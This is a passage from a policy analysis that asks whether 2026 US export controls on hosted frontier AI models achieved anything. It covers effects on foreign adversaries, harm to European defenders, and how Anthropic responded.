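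If the government wants a general rule for models, Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary classification that BIS keeps for newly sensitive items. BIS could define the models of concern by technical features and publish the definition, so that every developer would know whether it was covered. This would avoid much of the secrecy of a private letter, but it would not settle whether online use is an export.

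### Whether the controls worked

The June controls lasted 18 days, and there is no public evidence that they stopped a foreign intelligence service from doing anything. Any such evidence would probably be secret. Lutnick's letters therefore have to be judged mostly by what excluded users could have done instead and by the burden they placed on everyone else.

Hoefer distinguishes two theories that a government might follow. It could control a model only if the model adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's tests favour lifting the controls under the first theory but are irrelevant under the second. Hoefer defends the second by arguing that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may wait too long. This argument is convincing for published weights but less so for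 a hosted service, because the supplier can close an account, although it can't recall exploits it has already supplied.

If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, denying a foreign service the best American model only delays its access to similar capabilities. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though it gives no test results and does not expect them to match Mythos 5 soon. A few months could still matter in a war, because the side that finds a vulnerability first may use it before the other side fixes it.

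A ban by nationality also depends on users telling the truth. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a case from late 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The case suggests that hosted access is useful to a hostile state, which supports the government's concern. But a group able to run such an operation can probably also get an account in someone else's name.

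The order did serious harm to defenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June, shortly before the order. Within two days, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund puts the number at more than 100 within a week. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. The cut-off gave European governments another reason to fund their own models, which American export law would not reach as easily.

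Some of the evidence against the controls is weaker than the rest. The senators' August letter, as CyberScoop reports it, says that a Chinese laboratory's share price nearly doubled while the controls were in force. Share prices move for many reasons, and this rise shows at most what investors expected. The senators also point out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to respond to a breach with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on American models interfered. But the breach came in July, after the export controls had ended. It shows that safeguards can hamper defenders, a problem that the new classifier on Fable 5 may well have made worse.

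The order clearly affected Anthropic. Within three weeks the company had built a new classifier, promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this continued cooperation that had begun before June. Still, an official could fairly claim that the threat of an indefinite ban had produced faster repairs than a request would have.

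That is success at regulating a domestic company, which is different from keeping a technology out of foreign hands, and export law is a clumsy way to regulate a company. A restriction limited to the countries named in the Senate bill would have spared ENISA and Legion's staff in Canada, but it would have made evasion through third countries easier. It would also have required Anthropic to know where its users came from, and Anthropic did not know this on 12 June.
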